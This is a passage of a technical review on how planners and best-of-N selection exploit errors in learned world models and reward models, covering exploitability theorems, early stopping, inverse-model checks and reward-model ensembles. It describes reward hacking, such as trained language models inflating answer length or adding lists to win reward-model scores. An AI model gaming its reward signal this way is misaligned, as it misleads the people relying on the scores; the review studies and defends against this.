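The discounting analysis uses an earlier result by Jiang and colleagues, in which planning with a discount factor g instead of the true γ multiplies the error term by 1/(1 − g)². Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts this multiplier from 10,000 to 100. But it can also increase the loss from short-sightedness by as much as 90, when the highest possible return is 100.

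The experimental results look better than this bound. In random problems with ten states and two actions, Arumugam and colleagues built models from 5 to 50 short trajectories. An intermediate discount factor gave the best true performance, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data. Planning as if some actions would be random had nearly the same effect.

A short horizon can also prevent the planner from solving a task or avoiding a hazard. For example, Younger's planners were safer when they looked further ahead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting the amount of optimization in general would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, and lists a limited planning horizon as a separate option.

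### Why an imperfect model is almost always exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that restricting the allowed policies almost never removes exploitation completely if the set of policies is still large. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in reality. Suppose the allowed set contains a policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every small change to that policy. Then a model is unexploitable only if it ranks all the policies in their true order or gives them all the same value.

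The proof compares how the predicted and true returns respond to small changes in a policy. Suppose one change raises the predicted return by 3 and the true return by 1, while another raises both by 1. Adding the first change and subtracting twice the second raises the predicted return by 1 but lowers the true return by 1, so choosing by predicted return would select the worse policy.

A combination like this exists unless the two returns increase fastest in exactly the same direction. The model is safe only if the directions match throughout the set. Each return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so if the two returns rank policies the same way in one small region, they must rank them the same way everywhere.

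The theorem still applies if the set contains only policies whose return is within a small distance of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies. It also covers most limits around a reference policy, because a KL limit or a likelihood cap normally allows small changes in every direction. But it only shows that at least one pair of policies is ranked wrongly. The two policies may differ very little in return, and a cap can still keep serious failures rare.

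Restricting the planner to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. Under mild conditions, for any such list, a reward function has an imperfect but useful substitute that never reverses the ranking of two policies on the list. The paper gives a counterexample to the same claim for world models, and leaves open which conditions would make it true.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

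Small reversals may be harmless, so the paper also defines a weaker standard. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, its predicted return is more than ε higher for one while the true return is more than ε higher for the other. This requires the predicted return of at least one of the two policies to be off by more than ε, so a model whose errors are all at most ε is not ε-exploitable.

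Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tightest possible bound on the error in any policy's return is

δh(h − 1)/(1 + δ(h − 1)).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

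If the effective horizon is at most H, no pair of policies is ε-exploitable, however hard the planner searches. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), so doubling the horizon for the same ε requires cutting the model error δ to a quarter.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A 25-step horizon requires δ to be at most about 0.0017, and a 100-step horizon (γ = 0.99) requires at most about 0.0001.

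The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and δ is the model's worst error over all of them, including actions that never appear in the data. For a model trained offline, δ could be close to 1, which gives a safe horizon of barely more than 1 + ε steps. To plan further ahead with this guarantee, a developer would have to exclude the states and actions where the model is badly wrong. A penalty or a cap on likelihood only makes those states and actions less likely, so it doesn't lower δ.

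## Comparing penalties with early stopping, consistency checks and model repair

A disagreement penalty needs several predictions for every plan and a tuned weight, so a developer should first test whether a simpler method works as well. The main alternatives are to stop the search sooner, check each plan against its own prediction, or fix the model. Tian and colleagues tried all of these on the same 148 Wall problems, using CEM without replanning. Every row below uses 300 candidates per round for 30 rounds, except early stopping, which runs fewer rounds.

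| Method | Success on Wall | Adversarial rate | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No countermeasure | 0.39 | 52% | nothing |
| Clipping actions | 0.52 | 37% | the range of recorded actions |
| Early stopping | 0.56 | not reported | about 50 problems to run in a simulator |
| Ensemble penalty | 0.61 | not reported | five predictors |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 | 10% | one small extra network |
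| Corrected training labels | 0.82 to 0.85 | 3% to 5% | correct positions and some fine-tuning |

The ensemble did clearly worse than the round-trip check (p = 0.002), but Wall is an unusual task and the table covers only one budget.

### Stopping when the predicted cost stalls

Early stopping caps the search budget, so the planner can't search past the cap even on a faster computer. The cap is hard to choose. An obvious rule is to stop when the search no longer seems to be making progress. Zhang and colleagues smooth the average predicted cost of the elites and stop once it has improved by less than 1% for two rounds in a row, but always run at least three rounds.

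Stopping early saves some computation on tasks where success levels off. On TwoRoom, PushT and Reacher, the planner stopped after 22 to 28 rounds on average, and its success was within 3 points of the full 30-round search. A variant that tracks only the best-scoring plan stopped after 9 to 15 rounds with similar success.

Early stopping gives almost no protection on tasks where success falls as the search continues. On Wall, the planner stopped after 29 rounds on average and succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% at the peak in round 11. On Cube, it stopped after 28 rounds and reached 63.3%, compared with 67.3% for a fixed 10 rounds. The predicted cost was still falling in both cases because the search was exploiting errors in the model.

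### Why predicted cost can't show when to stop

Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the predicted cost can be safe on every problem. The proof uses two problems whose predicted costs are identical in every round but whose plans do differently when executed. With invented numbers, the chance that the current plan succeeds might be:

| | Before round 10 | Rounds 10 to 19 | Round 20 onwards |
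| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Problem B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The rule has the same inputs in both problems, so it stops at the same round in both. Stopping before round 20 loses 0.6 on problem B, and stopping at round 20 or later loses 0.5 on problem A, so any rule loses at least 0.5 on one of them.

In general, the guaranteed loss is the smaller of δ₀, the drop in success on A, and δ′, the late gain on B. Stopping at random helps a little, but the expected loss on one of the problems is still at least δ₀δ′/(δ₀ + δ′), or about 0.27 here.

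The planner computes the whole cost trace inside the model, so if it uses the same model, start image and goal image in two environments that behave differently, it produces the same trace in both.

However, this is a worst-case result. Zhang and colleagues didn't find such a pair on Wall or Cube, and a rule could still do well on average if these pairs are rare. The proof also assumes that the planner uses one search depth for a whole episode, whereas a planner that replans chooses a depth each time.

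### Choosing the stopping point from real outcomes

Executing some plans can provide the missing information. Tian and colleagues ran the planner on about 50 separate problems per task, executed its plan after every round, and picked the round with the highest success. Stopping there raised success on the test problems from 0.39 to 0.56 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.68 on Cube. Success on TwoRoom stayed at 0.77.

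Early stopping is a useful control for any penalty because it takes little compute. However, even a perfect rule that picked the best round for each problem could only return plans that the search had already found. Based on the adversarial-rate counts, this limits success to 82% on Wall, 76% on Cube and 83% on TwoRoom. A method that changes how the planner ranks plans can exceed that limit.

In Chen's small PushT test, even a perfect choice between stopping at 4, 8 or 12 updates, made after seeing the outcomes, would have solved only 9 of 16 cases, the same as always stopping at 4.

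A developer would also need to choose the round again for each task, and after retraining or compressing the model.

### Stopping when disagreement rises

Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover rules that also use disagreement between predictions, but the same argument would work for two problems with identical disagreement. They tested a guard that runs alongside the rule based on predicted cost and stops the search when disagreement among the elites exceeds γ times its lowest value so far.

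| Stopping rule on Cube | Success | Average rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 10 rounds | 71.3% | 10 |
| Fixed at 30 rounds | 61.0% | 30 |
| Cost rule only | 67.0% | 28.3 |
| Guard, γ = 1.15 | 68.7% | 18.1 |
| Guard, γ = 1.3 | 64.0% | 20.5 |
| Guard, γ = 1.5 | 66.7% | 22.3 |

The best guard recovered some of the lost success but still did worse than stopping after 10 rounds. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so it has a 95% interval of roughly ±7 points, and the differences between the guards could easily be noise.

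The guard did much worse on PushT. With γ = 1.3, it stopped the search after 12 rounds on average, and the planner succeeded 69.3% of the time, compared with 92% to 98% without the guard. Disagreement can evidently rise while the search is still finding better plans. On TwoRoom, the planner succeeded 82% of the time with the same setting, compared with 86% without the guard.

Four other detectors did no better at separating Cube from the tasks where success levels off, even though one of them compared the predicted cost with the real outcome.

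Tian and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to identify individual bad plans. Among problems that CEM had solved at some point, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. No other score they tried exceeded 0.63 on either task. This makes it hard to build a stopping rule, which needs a threshold that works across problems. A penalty only has to tend to be higher for the bad candidates within one search, which is an easier requirement to meet.

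### The round-trip check

The round-trip check is a penalty of this kind. It uses an inverse model, which estimates the action that led from one state to the next. If the world model predicts that some actions will produce a certain movement, the inverse model should recover those actions from the predicted movement. A mismatch suggests that the prediction is wrong.

Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *ACID*, introduced this kind of check for planning with world models. Tian and colleagues adapted it to models that predict one state for every block of five actions. Their version works as follows:

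1. **Train the inverse model.** A small network g learns from recorded data to estimate the sum of the five actions between two consecutive latent states.
2. **Predict.** The world model predicts the states ẑ₀, ẑ₁, …, ẑ_H for each candidate plan, where H is the number of blocks.
3. **Read the actions back.** The planner applies g to each consecutive pair of predicted states.
4. **Measure the mismatch.** If s(a_t) is the sum of the planned actions in block t, the residual is r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖².
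5. **Add it to the cost.** The planner minimises ĉ + β·(σ(ĉ)/σ(r))·r, with the same rescaling in each round as for the ensemble penalty.

For example, suppose the actions in one block add up to 12, but the predicted states look like ones that were connected in the recorded data by actions adding up to 8. The squared mismatch is (12 − 8)² = 16, and it would be zero if the block's actions added up to 8.

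The network estimates the sum because the two states usually don't determine the individual actions. Moving one unit in each of five steps can lead to the same place as moving five units in the first step and then waiting. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums accurately (R² = 0.96), while a version that predicted single actions did no better than guessing their average (R² = −0.04).

A check on single actions therefore also penalises good plans. On Wall it raised success to only 0.64, and with replanning it lowered success from 0.88 to 0.76. Seo and colleagues report more consistent gains for their original method across four world models and six tasks.

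The check needs very little computation. The network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and using it added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. It raised success on Cube from 64% to 79%, above the 76% achievable with perfect stopping, so the search must have found solutions it would otherwise have missed. On Wall, it mainly kept the planner from losing solutions it had already found, because the share of problems solved at some point in the search barely changed, from 82% without the check to about 84% with it.

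### What three budgets show

Tian and colleagues also tested the check with three times as many candidates and with twice as many rounds. They did not test the other countermeasures in their study this way.

| Candidates × rounds | Wall, CEM | Wall, with check | Cube, CEM | Cube, with check | TwoRoom, CEM | TwoRoom, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 × 30 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
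| 900 × 30 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 300 × 60 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The results at 30 and 60 rounds on Wall don't show whether the check lowers the failure rate at every search budget or only delays failure, but a smaller search helps distinguish the two. In the tests with replanning, the first search stopped after 10 rounds, and its plan succeeded 54% of the time without the check and 66% with it. That is a gain of only 12 percentage points, so the check didn't lower the failure rate by the same amount at every budget.

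The peak rose from 0.56 to at least 0.76, so the effect also can't be a pure delay, which would leave the peak's height unchanged. The check seems to have both raised the peak and moved the onset from about 11 rounds to somewhere later. The results at 30 and 60 rounds fit the unprotected curve moved up by 20 points and to the right by a factor of about three.

The check didn't appear to slow the decline. Once success was falling, doubling the rounds lowered it by 11 points with or without the check. If the decline continued at that rate, success with the check would drop below the unprotected planner's best result at a little over 100 rounds.

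This reading is tentative because the 11-point fall with the check, measured on 148 problems, has an unpaired 95% interval of about 1 to 21 points. Tian and colleagues also chose β separately for the tests with replanning, so the 10-round result may come from a slightly different planner.

A continued decline would make sense because the inverse model is also a learned network, so a planner that minimises the residual along with the predicted cost is searching for plans on which the inverse model is wrong. The check helped at 20 rounds, where 80% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost, compared with 44% without the check. Nobody has published the same measurement at 60 rounds.

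On Cube and TwoRoom, success with the check was about the same at all three budgets. But success without the check also hardly declined between 30 and 60 rounds, so there was little decline for the check to prevent.

### Where the check lowers success

The check works best for planners that lose many of the solutions they find. This table lists the other planners Tian and colleagues tested, all without replanning, ordered by their adversarial rate without the check.

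| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
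| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Success fell for all five planners with an adversarial rate of 8% or less. Some of these drops amount to only a few problems, but the 15-point drop on PushT with JEPA-WM is large. When a planner rarely loses a good plan, the check has little to fix, and its errors can make the planner reject good plans. Tian and colleagues chose β from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, so tuning couldn't turn the check off.

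The sum of the actions is also a poor summary on some tasks, such as pushing an object with an arm, where the result depends on where and when the arm makes contact. Tian and colleagues say that the sum suits tasks where the actions within a block add up, as on Wall, Cube and TwoRoom.

A sensible approach is to measure the adversarial rate on about 50 problems first and use the check only if the rate is high. Across 14 settings, the adversarial rate and the gain from the check had a rank correlation of 0.85.

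*FICReg* applies the same idea during training, using a frozen inverse model to check the world model's predictions. This keeps the inverse model out of the planner's objective, where a long search can exploit it.

### Correcting the labels on Wall

The methods described so far leave the model's errors uncorrected. On Wall, these errors came from the stored positions, which record only half of each movement. Tian and colleagues corrected the positions in two ways and fine-tuned DINO-WM on each version. Using positions from the simulator raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. With positions read from the images, the rates were 0.85 and 3%.

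They also checked whether the extra training alone could explain the gain. On 50 problems, fine-tuning on the original labels gave a success rate of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for the corrected ones, so the original labels were the problem.

This repair removes the exploiting plans instead of trying to detect them, so there is good reason to expect a flatter curve. But Tian and colleagues report results for the repaired models only at 30 rounds. The round-trip check recovered most of the same gain without requiring anyone to know about the fault, and the remaining difference between it and the model corrected with the simulator could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

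Lower prediction error alone doesn't show that a model has been repaired. Tian and colleagues recalculated some normalisation statistics in the released TwoRoom model, which cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012. But CEM's success went from 0.77 to 0.76, and its adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### Updating the model during use

If the training data don't cover a region that the agent has to enter, there are no labels there to correct. Zhang and colleagues tested online updates in the TwoRoom experiment that left one region out of the training data. As the agent acted, they kept training the predictor on the agent's new observations, mixed with old data to limit forgetting. As a control, they made the same updates with the observed outcomes shuffled, so that actions no longer matched their results.

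| Model trained without the region | No updates | Online updates | Shuffled updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 3 epochs | 37.2% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| After 5 epochs | 44.0% | 62.8% | 55.6% |

The updates recovered 38% and 48% of the gap to models trained on the same amount of data that included the region. With a model trained on another data sample, success rose from 54.7% to 69.3%. The updates were more consistent than the disagreement penalty, which helped on only one of the two samples.

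About half or more of the gain also appeared with shuffled outcomes, so not all of it came from learning what the actions do. Zhang and colleagues note that the shuffled data still contain information about the states the agent visited.

Online updates didn't reliably help elsewhere. On Reacher, they changed success by −6.8, +2.4, −4.0 and +0.3 points in four tests, even though prediction error on the new observations fell by about 40%. Online updates also require the agent to visit places where its model is wrong, which may be unacceptable if a mistake there breaks a safety limit.

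### Training on the planner's own actions

Another repair is to make the model most accurate for the actions the planner chooses. Kim and colleagues do this by reweighting the recorded data in two stages. They first give more weight to rare actions, so the model trains as if every action were equally common. They then continue training with weights based on how often the planner picks each action, a step they call retargeting. If an action makes up 2% of the data but 40% of the planner's choices, each example of it counts 20 times as much. A cap on the weights keeps training stable.

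They tested this on a simulated arm that pushes blocks around a table. Regret measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, on a scale where 0 is the best action and 1 is a random choice. When 5% of the recorded clips departed from the arm's default action, reweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and retargeting cut it to 0.14. When only 0.5% of clips did, regret stayed at about 0.72 with every method, because reweighting can't add missing examples.

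Kim and colleagues also varied the search budget. With 5% of clips departing from the default, raising it from 16 to 128 candidates lowered regret from 0.45 to 0.30 with the standard model and from 0.39 to 0.18 with the retargeted one. The drop was larger with the retargeted model, but regret fell with both, so the test doesn't cover the range where more search does harm.

With 0.5%, extra search didn't help, but adding 300 clips of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. In a similar comparison, 300 clips of actions sampled from the planner cut it only to 0.41, because this planner stays close to the recorded behaviour.

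The full method, CURE, decides when to reweight, when to collect data and when to average more predictions. With 5% of clips departing from the default and every method using the same number of predictions per action, CURE's average regret over four tasks was 0.192, compared with 0.236 for a pessimistic score from ten models and 0.276 for subtracting a multiple of the spread of one model's predictions. But reweighting every model automatically is a bad idea, because it raised average regret from 0.126 to 0.173 when 25% of clips departed from the default.

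Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found that training a world model on the planner's own plans can fail to raise the planner's success rate. They ran a gradient planner with DINO-WM, executed its plans in the simulator and fine-tuned the model on what happened. With replanning and 50 test problems per task, success rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall.

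Agrawal and colleagues got better results with a different kind of fine-tuning. They made small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the model's error, and trained the model to predict the original outcomes. Success rose to 92% on PushT, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. They attribute this to a smoother cost surface with fewer false minima. Smoothness matters most for a planner that follows gradients, so the gains may not carry over to CEM.

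### When the cost function is wrong

A planner can fail because its objective is wrong, even when the model's predictions are good enough. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom, where CEM reached only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The planner minimised squared distance between latent states, but beyond about 120 units, latent distance shrank slightly as real distance grew, so moving away from the goal could improve the objective. A disagreement penalty wouldn't fix this, because several models could agree on an accurate prediction and the planner would still score it wrongly.

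Singh changed only the cost function. Using the distance between state positions, decoded with a linear map, raised success to 88%. A small network that estimated the number of steps to the goal raised it to 98%, apparently because it also learned that crossing the wall takes longer. With the original developers' weights, the linear map did better, raising success from 14% to 70%, while the network raised it to only 34%. Their predictor is less accurate, and the network was unreliable on the states it predicted. These results all come from one environment, with 50 episodes each.

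A developer with a simulator can test whether the learned predictor or the planning cost is at fault by replacing the predictor with the simulator during planning. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) includes this test. On TwoRoom, when the cost was the squared distance, perfect predictions lowered success by 5 to 8 points, so better predictions alone wouldn't have helped. When the cost was based on distances through a graph of latent states, the planner solved every problem with perfect predictions. On Cube and PushT, perfect predictions raised success with the graph-based cost by 7 to 24 points, so prediction errors still mattered there.

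## What best-of-N selection in language models shows about larger budgets

Few tests of planners vary the search budget with a countermeasure in use, and those that do cover a narrow range. Language model researchers have tested a simpler kind of search, best-of-N selection, with budgets spanning more than four orders of magnitude. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Best-of-N is in effect a one-step planner. Each answer is a candidate plan, the reward model's score replaces the predicted cost (though higher is now better), and N is the search budget.

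The language model draws every answer independently of the scores, so one large pool can be used to estimate results for all smaller budgets. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, sort a pool of T answers by score. The answer in position i from the bottom is the highest-scoring in a random subset of n answers with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(T, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true scores with these weights estimates the expected true score of the selected answer for every n up to T. This method doesn't work for CEM, because each round's samples depend on earlier scores.

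### A curve tested up to 60,000 answers

Human ratings are too expensive for a sweep this large, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and let the search use only one of the smaller models.

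They measured the amount of search by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N this is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict a search with 60,000 answers. The prediction held.

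The formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. Because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, the score declines very slowly as N increases. A curve that peaks at 100 answers would return to its starting point at about 5 million, then keep falling without limit.

Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it from 100 answers to about 5 million. It would also halve the slope that the curve approaches at very large budgets. A better reward model can therefore both delay and slow the downturn, and β fell smoothly as the reward models got larger.

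More training data helped too, though the fits gave no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified setting, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed

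σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

This limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, so no form of pessimism can exceed it. For best-of-N, the limit stops rising once N passes about five times pM. Extra data raises it slowly. If p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues found that gains proportional to √(log M) fitted their experiments well, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

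### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to get high scores. They added penalties of various strengths on its KL divergence from the original model. The true score depended only on that divergence, whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would.

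Such a penalty seems to make the true score plateau over training steps. But when the true score is plotted against KL divergence, the penalty doesn't improve it, and the peak is no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings, and they didn't test the penalty with best-of-N.

### Two verdicts on reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models from the same pretrained network, on the same data, with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. A larger reward model again stood in for the true reward, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

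With N up to 12,500, the true score showed no downturn with the minimum or the variance penalty. There was also no downturn with the mean when the labels were clean, but there was one when a quarter of them were wrong. At the largest N, the ensembles improved the true score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

This is among the best evidence that a disagreement penalty can keep working over a wide range of budgets, but it doesn't rule out that the penalty only delays the decline. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a countermeasure that only halves β can move the peak far past 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, where the optimization went further, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline without removing it. Removing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed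 a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times. They then built five-member ensembles whose members differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed, and combined the members' scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

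Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. On a summarisation task with N up to 64, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with only different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models that share their pretraining tend to overrate each other's top-scoring answers, so an ensemble of them misses some errors.

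The best-of-N searches stopped at 32 or 64 answers, so they provide little evidence about the decline. Declines appeared in reinforcement learning, often with single reward models, in many cases with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and rarely with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Scores from a separate language model not trained on the preference data showed more decline than scores from the evaluator trained on it.

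The ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing lists from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries instead became short and left out numbers, which left less to get wrong.

Both groups found that ensembles reduce overoptimization in reinforcement learning but don't reliably end it. Most of the remaining difference between their verdicts probably comes from the labels. Networks can fit randomly flipped labels in different ways, and in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the ensemble members disagreed much more when the labels were noisy. Human preferences, by contrast, contain regular patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that all the members learn and extend too far. This leaves little disagreement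 to penalise, as with dynamics models that share an error. Better ensembles don't explain Coste and colleagues' more positive verdict, since their ensemble members all shared the same pretraining.

### How much an ensemble slows the overestimate

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of an answer that really is that much better, so telling the two apart requires outside evidence of quality.

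They also bound how much the selected answer's average score overstates its quality. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bound is √(2v ln N), apart from a constant offset for each prompt, where v is the variance of the averaged error. In their tests, four reward models reduced v only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. By this formula, the ensemble's bound at 1,000 answers equals a single model's at 100, and its bound at a million equals a single model's at 10,000. The overestimate still grows with N, but more slowly at every budget.

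Their comparison of ensemble rules used five reward models, 32 answers per problem and 120 maths problems. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, and both the minimum and an uncertainty penalty did so for 10.8%. The 95% interval for this 0.8-point difference is about −2 to +4 points. Averaging all five reward models beat using a single one by 2.8 points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model solved only 3% of problems on one try, so this is a weak test of the penalty, and 32 answers is a small budget.

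### Why best-of-N degrades

An accurate reward model can still fail badly at large N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure its accuracy by the mean squared error ε² on the language model's ordinary answers. They then bound how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

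C/N + √(N·ε²).

C is the coverage coefficient, which is large when good answers are rare. If the better policy always gives a correct answer and the language model does so once in 20 tries, C is 20. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the search is more likely to include a good answer, while the second grows because the search is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

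With ε = 0.01, for example, the reward model could overrate 1% of answers by 0.1, or 0.01% of answers by 1. Both give the same mean squared error. A search over 100 answers often includes one overrated by 0.1 in the first case, and a search over 10,000 often includes one overrated by 1 in the second, so the possible loss rises from about 0.1 to about 1. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this order occur in some problems, and that even with the best N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), about 0.05 here, when a better method could reduce it to order ε.

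### Inference-time pessimism

Their alternative controls the amount of caution separately from the amount of search, using a second parameter β (unrelated to Gao and colleagues' β).

1. **Score.** The language model draws N answers and the reward model scores each one as r̂.
2. **Set a threshold.** The algorithm finds the λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over the N answers is 1.
3. **Choose at random.** It goes through a batch of answers and accepts each with probability proportional to max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), stopping at the first acceptance.

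If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.005, the threshold is 0.9. Only the top tenth of answers can then be selected, and the best answer becomes 20 times as likely as before. Drawing more answers changes neither the threshold nor the factor of 20. This is a soft version of the density-ratio cap that gives more weight to higher scores.

The weights come from penalising the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more severely than the KL divergence does. In the earlier example, where 1 in 1,000 plans was exploiting and the model overrated it by 10, the planner chose an exploiting plan 96% of the time under a KL penalty with a weight of 1. A chi-squared penalty with the same weight reduces that to 1.1%.

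Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic". For any fixed β, once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + βC + ε²/β,

and this bound doesn't grow with N. The name suggests a curve that never falls, but the guarantee is weaker. If performance at a moderate N happens to be better than the bound, it can still decline to the bound as N grows. What the theorem rules out is a decline without limit.

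This floor depends on coverage and accuracy, and more search can't improve either. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.0022 and each of the three terms is about 0.045. If the true ε is 0.05 and the developer keeps the same β, the last term alone exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1.

The experiments used up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on maths and chemistry questions from MMLU. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

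| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-8,192 | MMLU, pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

On GSM8K, pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model and reduced accuracy only slightly with the two strongest. On MMLU, the largest gain came with Gemma-RM. Many of the differences are within the error bars. The comparison also favours pessimism, because pessimism uses its best β, while best-of-N uses all 8,192 answers rather than its best N. The sweep over N is more informative. With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, while accuracy under pessimism kept rising. That rise is consistent with the theorem and with accuracy levelling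 off at a larger N.

### Penalising unusual answers one at a time

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it discourages every unusual answer, even those the reward model scores correctly. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then penalise each new answer by the network's prediction error on that answer. This needs only one reward model.

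The results below show accuracy on GSM8K at the best N and at N = 512 for several penalty weights, which is close to the grid that a budget sweep needs. A weight of 1 ignores the reward model entirely.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 1.3 |
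| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% | 1.5 |

The penalty raises the peak and shrinks the drop after it, so the penalized search beats the unprotected search even at the unprotected search's best budget. The drop could be smaller because the decline is slower, or because the peak comes later and leaves less room to fall before 512 answers. Searches with several thousand answers would help show which explanation is right.

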